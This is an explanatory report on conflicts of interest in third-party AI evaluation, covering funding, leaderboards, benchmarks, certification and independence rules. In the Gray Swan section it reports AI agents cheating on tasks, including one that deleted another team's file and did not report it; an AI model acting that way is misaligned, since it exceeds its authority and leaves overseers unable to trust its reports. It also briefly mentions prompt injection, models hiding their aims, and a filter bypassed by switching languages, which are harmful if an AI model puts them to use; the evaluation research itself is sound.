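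The American government also has far more power over developers than a non-profit does. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, point out that the government controls export licences for AI chips and can bring competition cases, and that the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. Such power makes it harder for a developer to refuse access. But the three writers argue that it creates another conflict of interest, because officials could want models that secretly favour the president or the agencies that use them, and every government body now able to test for this belongs to the executive branch.

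Dillingham and colleagues expect CAISI, a government tester, to be well motivated to find a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but not one that secretly favours CAISI's own superiors. They base this on the tester's incentives and don't report any case of such a hidden loyalty. They would like Congress to set up a separate testing team.

Governments can also depend on one another. Ten national institutes have taken part in three published joint testing exercises, and Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from labelling data to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published records don't show it running a model. A government institute without its own computing power and access may be independent of developers but still have to accept another government's choice of tests.

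Free public inspection can work well where inspectors have legal powers. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared California workplaces that the state's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with similar workplaces it had not picked. Injury rates fell by about 9% at the picked workplaces relative to the others. The employers paid no fee, but they didn't choose the inspector or the date, and the inspector could fine them. AI institutes that test by invitation also provide a free service, but they don't have these powers.

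### How free checks affect developers

The case for or against free validation depends on how it changes developers' behaviour as well as on the evaluator's independence. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and much of it comes from other fields.

#### Wider use and help for small firms

A free check should reach companies that couldn't otherwise afford one. For decades, the US Department of Energy has paid university teams to do free energy audits of small and medium-sized factories. Soren Anderson and Richard Newell found in 2004 that the factories carried out about half of the recommended projects. So companies do act on free advice, at least when they expect it to save them money. They are less likely to welcome advice to delay a product after a safety test.

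Making a service free doesn't guarantee that many people will use it. Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram studied a programme in Michigan that insulated poor families' homes at no charge. The researchers' team visited and telephoned families and helped them with the forms, but only about 6% of the households it approached took part. AI testing has similar obstacles. In the Gemini pilot, the added computing cost was less than 5%, according to MINT, and the main expense was the staff time needed for legal agreements and code reviews. A small company without lawyers or security engineers might have to spend a lot to take part, even if the test is free.

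Several governments have tried to lower these barriers. In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, set up by a government agency, matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Public matching programmes can help a small company that doesn't know whom to hire. But the foundation also has ties to the industry, since its leading members include Google, Microsoft and IBM, which sell AI.

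In the same year, the British government announced an £11 million fund for AI assurance, to help develop new ways of testing AI systems. A government grant can make an assessor depend on the government, though not on the company it assesses. This matters most if the assessor later tests a system that the government has bought.

In 2023, a group of researchers and officials proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to validate medical AI in American health care. Small hospitals would benefit most, since few can check whether a tool that worked at a large teaching hospital will work on their own patients. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members included Google, Microsoft and large hospital systems, promoted the idea. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that such organisations might judge their competitors' products. The coalition's draft rules, published that October,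 required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure wouldn't fully answer the objection, because a laboratory can judge a rival's product too harshly as well as favour a partner's.

#### Repeated attempts

A developer that pays for each test has a reason to limit the number. If tests are free, it can keep testing until it gets a good result by chance. Something like this has happened on a public leaderboard where ordinary users compare chatbots' answers without being paid. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, as MINT notes.

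In the earlier example of auditor shopping, a model that should fail had a 16% chance of passing one test. With 27 independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once would be 99%. Meta's versions were different models, so Meta's best score partly reflected real differences in quality, but luck would also have raised it.

The danger of repeated attempts is greatest for automated tests that anyone can rerun. METR and the government institutes charge nothing, but they have too few staff to test the same model dozens of times. An evaluator that offers a free automated test could limit the number of attempts or publish how many each developer has made.

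#### Less testing inside the company

Free outside testing might also lead developers to do less of their own. This is plausible but has not yet been shown. In the 75 system cards covered by *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, developers still ran about two thirds of the cited evaluations themselves. That figure doesn't show whether they would have run more without free outside tests.

Free outside work has value to developers. OpenAI drew on METR's and Redwood's inquiry when it wrote its own account of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI was also conducting its own investigation at the time, so the free work supplemented the company's effort.

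Whether outside tests replace internal ones probably depends on what they look for. Apollo has argued, in an essay that MINT summarises, that a developer's engineers are best placed to find the faults they already want to fix. Outsiders are most useful for problems the developer has little reason to examine, such as whether a model learned during training to hide its aims. A free evaluator that focuses on those problems does less of the developer's ordinary work.

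#### Cheap publicity

A developer can advertise that an outsider tested its model without saying what the outsider found. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, published on Google DeepMind's website, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) present the Gemini pilot as a way of "building trust". They explain the method and name the partners but give no results. They also don't claim that the test showed Gemini to be safe, and it is legitimate to announce a trial of new technology.

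The announcement shows that free evaluations can produce publicity, but not that the publicity changes anyone's mind. Nobody has tested whether customers think better of a model after reading that a non-profit examined it. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing some buyers a system card with an evaluator's name but no findings, and showing others the same card without the name.

#### Undercutting paid auditors

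A company is unlikely to pay for validation that a non-profit will do for free. Free evaluators could therefore keep commercial auditors from entering the market, which would leave the field dependent on a few donors. This is partly why some evaluators charge. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, bills commercial developers at market rates where practical "to avoid subsidizing private actors", according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. It may do free work for governments, standards bodies and other non-profits.

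FAR.AI also limits income from commercial developers to 10% of its revenue, so it could survive losing all of them. It keeps the right to publish insights that aren't confidential and says it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. However, even though it charges a fee, it faces the same limits on publication as unpaid evaluators, because it signs confidentiality agreements that often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models.

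Free work does not yet appear to have driven out paid work. Apollo expected more demand than it could meet as a non-profit, even though METR and two governments were testing models for free. The reason may be that these organisations test for different things. The risk of free work displacing paid work would grow if free evaluators started to offer the routine audits that commercial firms hope to sell.

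The case for a subsidy is strongest where the developer can't pay. Charities and taxpayers have much less reason to cover validation costs for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, unless taking a fee from that company would compromise the evaluator. Paying the fee through a common fund would avoid the choice between subsidising the company and compromising the evaluator.

### Do free evaluators lend developers legitimacy?

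Some critics think that free evaluations do more harm than good. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, accuses METR, Apollo and the UK institute of using charitable and public money to test companies' products "for free, with no strings attached". (Apollo does charge developers for evaluations, so the description doesn't fit it well.)

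The argument rests on three main claims. Evaluations can only reduce risk if someone has the power to stop a dangerous model, and no one had that power. Testing also shifts the burden of proof to outsiders, who have to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. Finally, evaluators call themselves independent while relying on developers for access, so their silence about extreme risks looks like reassurance.

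The essay says that unnamed insiders told its author they couldn't criticise AI companies in public without losing access to models. Nobody else can check this, but it is consistent with METR's own account of how relationships affected its decisions. The author also has an interest in the question, because the essay advises donors to stop funding evaluations and suggests ControlAI, to which the author has a disclosed connection, as an alternative.

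Several readers replied beneath the essay. One pointed to existing AI laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and said evaluators' work had helped get such laws passed. Another argued that a legislature can more easily require outside testing if organisations already know how to do it. A third reply was that, in countries such as Britain and the United States, people who want a new restriction usually have to make the case for it, whatever evaluators do.

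These replies are stronger against the claim that evaluations are useless than against the claim about legitimacy. Government testing has led developers to fix safety problems, as Brundage and colleagues reported, so companies sometimes act on results without a legal order. But a test that improves a model can still lead the public to overestimate how closely anyone supervises the company.

Evaluators have tried to correct that impression. The UK institute has said it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe". In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement about its early work, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight, and that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. Those projects were informal trials under confidentiality agreements. METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation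 that its findings would influence the release.

METR's later work is closer to an audit. The organisation has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk, and in the Frontier Risk Report it published conclusions that the companies had no right to veto. The old disclaimer doesn't apply to those projects, but it shows what readers can miss when a developer mentions an evaluator. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, for example, named METR's predecessor as an early tester, but it also disclosed the more important fact that the testers had not seen the final model.

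An evaluator can correct a misleading impression only if its agreement with the developer lets it describe what it did. METR and Redwood secured that right before they started work at OpenAI. For an unpaid evaluator, this right may be more valuable than a fee, because readers can then see the limits of the work even when the developer controls much of the evidence.

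## Can a firm that sells to AI developers also rate them fairly?

METR and the government institutes need developers' cooperation but don't sell them anything, whereas several organisations that publish scores for AI models also sell to the developers. A public score reaches far more people than an audit report, and a developer can quote a good one in its advertising. These organisations therefore have something their customers want, even if nobody ever offers business in exchange for a better score.

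Proving that this conflict of interest distorted a score requires showing that a rater with nothing to sell to AI developers would have published a different score using the same method.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems written by professional mathematicians. The best models of the time solved less than 2% of them. Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret so that companies couldn't train models on them.

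Epoch's announcement of the benchmark didn't mention that OpenAI had commissioned it. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper on 20 December, the same day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Some mathematicians who had written problems for it didn't know who was paying for the problems.

After public criticism in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said Epoch had agreed not to reveal its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch then prepared a set of about 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI.

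Epoch concealed its sponsor, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that Epoch favoured OpenAI in its scoring. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, even though this was lower than the figure its sponsor had reported. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 with more computing power and on an older set of problems.

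Outsiders can use the withheld problems to look for a leak. If OpenAI's models did much better on the problems OpenAI had seen than on the withheld ones, and other companies' models didn't, that would suggest a leak. The comparison with other companies matters because the two sets may differ in difficulty. However, a score of 30% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so this check could miss a modest advantage.

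#### Epoch's later clients

Epoch now promises to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Epoch AI lists these engagements with AI developers:

| Developer | Work | Year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath | 2024/25 |
| OpenAI | An audit of FrontierMath's data | 2026 |
| OpenAI | A verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems | 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report | 2024/25 |
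| Google DeepMind | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Testing its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath | 2026 |
| xAI | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark | 2024 |

The list shows that two companies with competing models have both hired Epoch for work on the same benchmark. It doesn't include fees, so readers can't tell how much income Epoch would lose if either company left. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its partners. Before accepting a project, it also asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

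OpenAI is no longer the only funder of this work. In March 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, and Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot of Open Problems. Epoch also invests part of its funds in a diversified portfolio that includes semiconductor and AI shares. Epoch says this gives it more money when its work matters most. The shares give Epoch a small financial interest in good news about AI generally, though one model's score is unlikely to change the portfolio's value much.

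### Who may see the questions

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret protects it only if the companies it scores can't see them. OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath, which was secret from the public and from OpenAI's competitors.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, favor keeping a benchmark's current questions private and publishing its procedures. Published questions get into training data, which makes scores less informative. Publishing the procedures lets readers see who wrote the questions, how the benchmark's makers check for leaks and who governs the benchmark. The paper's mathematical model clarifies this argument but doesn't test it, because the model assumes these effects.

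In the same model, a developer could influence a benchmark without anyone falsifying a score, by persuading the benchmark's makers to give more weight to tasks the developer's models do well. In the model, the incentive to do so grows with the rewards for a high score and with how easily the makers can be influenced. Choosing which tasks to include has the same effect as changing the weights. For example, a company whose models are good at mathematics gains from a famous mathematics benchmark even if every score on it is correct.

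Keeping questions private doesn't always make scores more useful. Dave and colleagues simulated a change from public benchmarks to ones that hid their questions and the weight given to each skill. They found that the gap between scores and users' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few. Preventing companies from studying for a test won't fix one that rewards skills users don't need.

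### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins a vote between them, leaving out ties, is

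1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and could then publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

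The researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models, without telling Arena, to see how much a second attempt could help. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both pairs.

Arena replied that two scores for the same model will differ by chance and that these differed by no more than expected. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can choose the higher of two scores benefits from chance, and one that can choose from 27 benefits more.

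The two sides also disagreed on several other points.

| Question | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Who could test privately? | A few preferred developers, under an unstated policy | Anyone, capacity permitting, under a policy public since March 2024 |
| How much does testing many versions add? | About 100 points from 10 versions, in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading as new votes arrive |
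| How much do open models take part? | Fully open-source models got 8.9% of the data | Open models make up 40.9% |
| Does training on Arena's data help? | It raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% | That test has 500 fixed questions, an AI judge and no human votes |

Arena has the better case on the size of the effect. The simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed that versions differ, and their paper is inconsistent about the gain, which it elsewhere puts at about 50 points from 20 versions. The dispute over open models is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues counted models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7% of the data, and adding them to the 8.9% gives nearly Arena's figure.

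Even if Arena's estimate of 11 points is right, private testing may still be unfair. Arena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. But the version Arena's voters prefer may not be the best for other users. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first public responses left out the main problem, which was that developers could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw the losers. Users could also have learned from the unpublished scores how consistently a developer builds good models.

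The clearest distortion came in April 2025, when Meta launched Llama 4 and advertised a second-place Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version tuned to appeal to voters had earned that rating. The released version later ranked about 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules.

Developers of popular models also receive more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's contests. A single model from either company took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Developers can use visitors' requests to prepare future models for the same voters. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

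Many of the researchers, including the first two named, worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and gave Arena their recommendations before publishing. They wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena promised less. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

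#### Arena's customers and investors

Sales of evaluations can't directly explain the private tests of early 2025, because Arena hadn't started selling evaluations yet. The company, then called LMArena, announced the paid service that September in *New Product*, offering evaluations to "enterprises, model labs, and developers". So the distortion arose while the leaderboard was still free to the developers it ranked. Arena relied on those developers for models, and on famous models to attract visitors.

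The commercial stakes are now much larger. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that the paid service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year, up from $30 million in January. Arena raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Andreessen Horowitz and Salesforce Ventures also took part.

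Some of these investors have also backed companies on the leaderboard. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, Lightspeed led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in xAI and Mistral. Because they have stakes in competing developers, they don't all gain from the same ranking.

There is no public evidence that paying Arena improves a model's rank. If Arena published a list of its customers with the dates they signed up, researchers could compare a customer's ratings before and after it started paying, much as economists did with bond ratings when S&P began charging issuers. For now, a reader can look at the margin of error, check for a provisional mark and find out whether the ranked version is the one on sale.

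### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models and sells products to protect them. On 1 December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

In the cheating test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

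OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results. The order among the leaders means little, because one scenario in which an agent always cheated would add four percentage points to its score. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Gray Swan also sells evaluations to the kind of company it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, it cited a test that Gray Swan had developed and run. A developer that ranks well has more reason to cite Gray Swan, and each citation helps Gray Swan find customers.

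Gray Swan also has a personal tie to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, one of its founders, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became head of the board's safety committee. The tracker's front page doesn't mention Kolter's role at OpenAI or name Gray Swan's customers, though it links to an independence policy.

None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies have invested heavily in making their agents behave well, so their models may simply cheat less. However, the headline above *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) calls their newest models "far less likely to cheat", and a headline like that is valuable to both companies.

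Gray Swan may also have rated its own product. It has used the name Cygnet for models that it hardens against attack. On 2 December it added results for a version of the Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet" to its benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If Gray Swan hardened that version, it wrote and ran a test that included its own product. Readers can at least see the company's name in the label and treat the score with more caution.

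Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so an outsider can't rerun the cheating test exactly. Another group could write similar scenarios and see whether the ranking holds, or Gray Swan could let a government institute rerun a random sample of the originals in confidence. Gray Swan promises to publish every result, which should prevent it from hiding an awkward one, but only 20 models have a cheating score so far. Readers could check whether the models without a score are mostly old ones or mostly customers' models.

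Disclosing how much income comes from developers would help readers judge the conflict. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, does this in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In 2025 it got 32% of its revenue from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and took nothing from the companies themselves. If it does a paid evaluation, it will say so and require the developer to do the same. Transluce depends considerably on Anthropic's staff for revenue, but readers who know these figures can allow for that when it compares the two companies.

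### Certifying controls that the certifier helped to design

A certificate gives readers less to check than a score because it usually shows only that a company passed. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) now promote a product for companies that make AI agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination of security controls with certification against AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents. Testers run technical tests on the agents and repeat them every quarter.

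Both organisations gain if more companies buy these checks. The AICPA sets the criteria for SOC 2 examinations, which its members sell. AIUC wants many companies to qualify for its certificate, but it also sells insurance that pays when a certified agent causes harm, which gives it a reason to make the certificate hard to get. How much that second incentive matters depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear itself. The product is too new to have a record of failures, so it is not yet known whether this conflict of interest distorts certification.

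A more serious problem arises if a firm helps a developer design its safety controls and then certifies them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the White House accord on AI calls for outside assessments but doesn't specify who may do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. The article discloses that Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications for assessors could bring it business. But anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the accord.

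A firm that reviews its own work may miss its mistakes, as well as being reluctant to admit them. Suppose a consultant builds a filter to stop an AI agent from revealing customers' records, and tunes it against 200 trick requests. If the same consultant later tests the filter with similar requests, the filter will pass. Someone who had never seen the filter might try a request in another language and get the records. The consultant's certificate could therefore be misleading even if the consultant was honest.

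Repeating the tests every quarter would catch a filter that stopped working after an update, but not an attack the consultant never thought of. A separate team at the same firm might find more, though it would still have to expose its colleagues' mistakes. Having a different firm choose the tests is safer. American law already bars auditors of listed companies from also doing some kinds of design work for them.

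A customer can ask the certified company who designed its controls, who chose the tests and which systems the certificate covers. The customer can also ask for the full SOC 2 report, which lists the controls, the auditor's tests and any exceptions the auditor found. Companies usually share that report only under a confidentiality agreement, so the public sees little more than the badge on the company's website.

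## Which rules can an auditor and a developer adopt to protect independence?

An auditor and a developer can adopt most safeguards without waiting for a law, either in the auditor's own policies or in the contract between them. For AI, the closest thing to a shared set of rules is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

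### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist, which METR filled in for its Frontier Risk Report. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) goes through AEF-1's clauses on conflicts of interest and looks for ties they would miss.

| Clause | Condition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" | Control by one of the developer's competitors |
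| 2.4 | "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation" | Ties that the checklist doesn't ask about, such as a donor's shares in the developer |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it | Nothing obliges the evaluator to end the tie |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Former jobs, past consulting and job offers |

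Brundage and colleagues note that AEF-1 also forbids pay that depends on results and calls for evaluators to choose their own methods. It bans a few arrangements but only requires disclosure of most ties. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 does not address an evaluator's hope of future access.

The gap in clause 2.2 may already matter. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside a developer with almost the same access as an employee. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't stop the work. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake had an effect, it would more likely make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI than too lenient.

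Evaluators wrote AEF-1, a standard for their own work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed, and the first-named author works at Transluce. These evaluators know from experience how developers can obstruct a test, but they also have a reason to write conditions that they already meet. Bak-Coleman notes that nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI and about a third are to the writers' own work. He thinks the standard would have fewer gaps if they had started from medical journals' conflict-of-interest policies.

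### Rules about money

Banning contingent fees is the least controversial safeguard against self-interest, but a developer can get around the ban without mentioning results. It could withhold the last payment until it "accepts" the report, or hint at a larger contract next year. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, more broadly rejects any payment "or other reward" that depends on the findings. Even a ban without loopholes does little about bias that the auditor doesn't notice.

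#### Limits on income from one client

An auditor can cap the share of its income that comes from any one client, so that it could afford to lose that client. Other professions typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under either limit, because there are so few frontier developers.

An evaluator that works only for frontier developers, and earns the same from each, would need at least ten clients to limit each to 10% of its income, or seven to limit each to 15%. With five such clients, it could get at most half its income from them under the 10% limit, or three quarters under the 15% limit. The rest would have to come from donors, governments or companies that only use AI.

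Accountants have a more gradual rule that might suit AI better. Under the IESBA code, an auditor that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years running has to consider having an outside accountant check the audit. After five years it normally has to resign. A young evaluator could follow a similar rule while it looks for more clients.

Income limits are easy to evade if they count only fees. The $400,000 in credits that METR and Redwood used in their inquiry at OpenAI would not count toward such a limit. A limit for AI auditors should include in-kind support and grants from foundations that own part of a developer.

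#### Shares in developers

Banning testers from holding a developer's shares removes their stake in its share price. Developers have started to ask for such a ban too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Brundage and colleagues would apply the ban strictly only to lead auditors. Everyone else on the audit would have to disclose any shares they hold. Because many people own a little of several AI companies through an index fund, lead auditors would disclose such indirect holdings but could keep them.

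An auditor may also have transferred shares in the developer to a relative. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, a founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, sets up an evaluation organisation and tests the company. No specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal the gift. A better question would be whether any close relative's wealth depends on the developer.

#### Other services

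A ban on non-audit services mainly addresses self-review, though it also reduces the income that an auditor stands to lose. An income limit can't replace the ban, because a large firm can do substantial business with a developer and still stay under the limit. Accenture, a consulting firm with revenue of about $70 billion a year, is one of the evaluators that Anthropic named in October 2026. No plausible evaluation fee would bring it near a 10% limit, but in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to sell services based on Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The Forum's letter opposes embedding any evaluator that has "other significant commercial business" with the developer, which leaves room to argue about what is significant.

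Certifiers have more specific rules. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which supplies the core rules on impartiality:

- A certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems.
- If a consultancy with ties to the certifier advised the client, the usual safeguard is a two-year wait before certification.
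- Anyone who personally advised the client must stay off its audit for two years.
- The people who decide whether to grant the certificate can't be the ones who carried out the audit.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 also acknowledges that the client's fee is a potential threat to impartiality, but still lets certifiers charge clients. Its rules on past consulting are stricter than AEF-1's, and the separate decision-maker is a useful idea for any evaluator with enough staff. A certifier can still come close to breaking the rules by selling general training, or by offering a "readiness review" that turns into advice on how to pass. Because the rules concern audits of management systems, they don't specify how much of a model a tester may see.

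### Rules about people

Cooling-off periods apply to testers who have just left a developer or hope to join one. Clause 2.4(5) of AEF-1 covers only people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time, but the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman found three evaluations with a tie that the narrower question did not cover. One researcher consulted for OpenAI, which credits him on GPT-4o's system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. A member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in October 2026 was discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this last case, so readers could learn of it even though the answer to the checklist question was "No". None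 of these cases shows that anyone's judgement suffered.

Research on credit ratings suggests that the prospect of a job can bias analysts. In a 2016 study, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. But Elisabeth Kempf found in 2020 that analysts who went on to work for investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues rating similar securities, perhaps because good work helped them get hired. Banning auditors from ever joining the industry they audit could remove that incentive to do good work. A better rule would take auditors off work on a developer as soon as they start talking to it about a job.

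Cooling-off periods are hard to enforce on people who have already left. American rating agencies must instead review a rating if an analyst who helped produce it joins the rated company within a year. An AI evaluator could do the same by having a colleague re-examine the departing tester's judgement calls.

#### Recusal

Recusal means someone with a conflict stays out of the affected work. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a partial version when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a relevant company, including one that makes a competing product, may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendation.

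Recusal works less well for AI evaluations, which seldom come down to a vote. A tester has most influence when choosing the tests, reading transcripts and deciding when to stop. For recusal to work, the person has to stay out of the team's documents and conversations as well as its final meeting, which is difficult in an organisation of 20 people.

Studies of the expert panels that advise the American drug regulator suggest that recusal matters more in some cases than in others. Peter Lurie and colleagues reported in 2006 that excluding members with conflicts would have made most votes less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have reversed any majority. Genevieve Pham-Kanter found in 2014 that members with ties only to the drug's maker tended to vote for the drug, while members with ties to several companies did not. If AI experts behave similarly, a large holding in one developer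 is more worrying than small holdings in several.

#### Rotation and signatures

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators who return repeatedly to the same developer consider rotating staff to limit familiarity, since those embedded with a developer may come to think like the people around them. An evaluator can meet a rotation rule without reducing familiarity by giving the lead a new title and keeping them on as an adviser. An evaluator with nobody else who can lead the tests could ask a second organisation to review the main judgement calls. In its letter, the Forum goes further and asks developers to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

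Requiring the lead auditor to sign a report makes one person answerable for it. That person has more to lose by softening a finding, but the softening is no more likely to be discovered. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved financial audits. In the United States, however, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found no clear improvement after audit firms had to start naming the partner in charge in 2017. Signatures cost almost nothing, but they may have little effect where few readers know the person who signed.

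#### When most experts have ties to developers

Applied strictly, these rules could exclude many qualified people because they have worked for developers or hold shares in them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces such links among the Forum's members. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a philanthropic funder of AI safety. Bak-Coleman treats careers like this as a sign of capture, but they are also to be expected in a young field with few employers.

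Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise for people who have recently left a developer. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them, they could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who has not recently worked there. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could check whether monitoring logs are complete, because she knows what the company records. The lead auditor would decide whether the monitoring is good enough. The audit report would have to justify the exception and disclose it prominently.

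The obvious way to abuse this arrangement is to appoint a lead auditor who merely signs what the subcontractor writes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that a lead auditor could be a front under any set of rules. The lead's signature helps a little, and would help more if the report listed which judgements the subcontractor made.

The proposed ban on holding shares would be hard for some former employees of private companies to meet, because they often can't sell their shares at short notice. It also covers only shares in the company under audit, so someone with a fortune in Anthropic shares could lead an audit of OpenAI. Extending the ban to competitors' shares would close that gap, but it could also disqualify most people who have worked at any frontier developer. A reasonable middle course would apply the extension only to lead auditors, because they make the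 final judgements and each audit needs only one.

### Access and the right to publish

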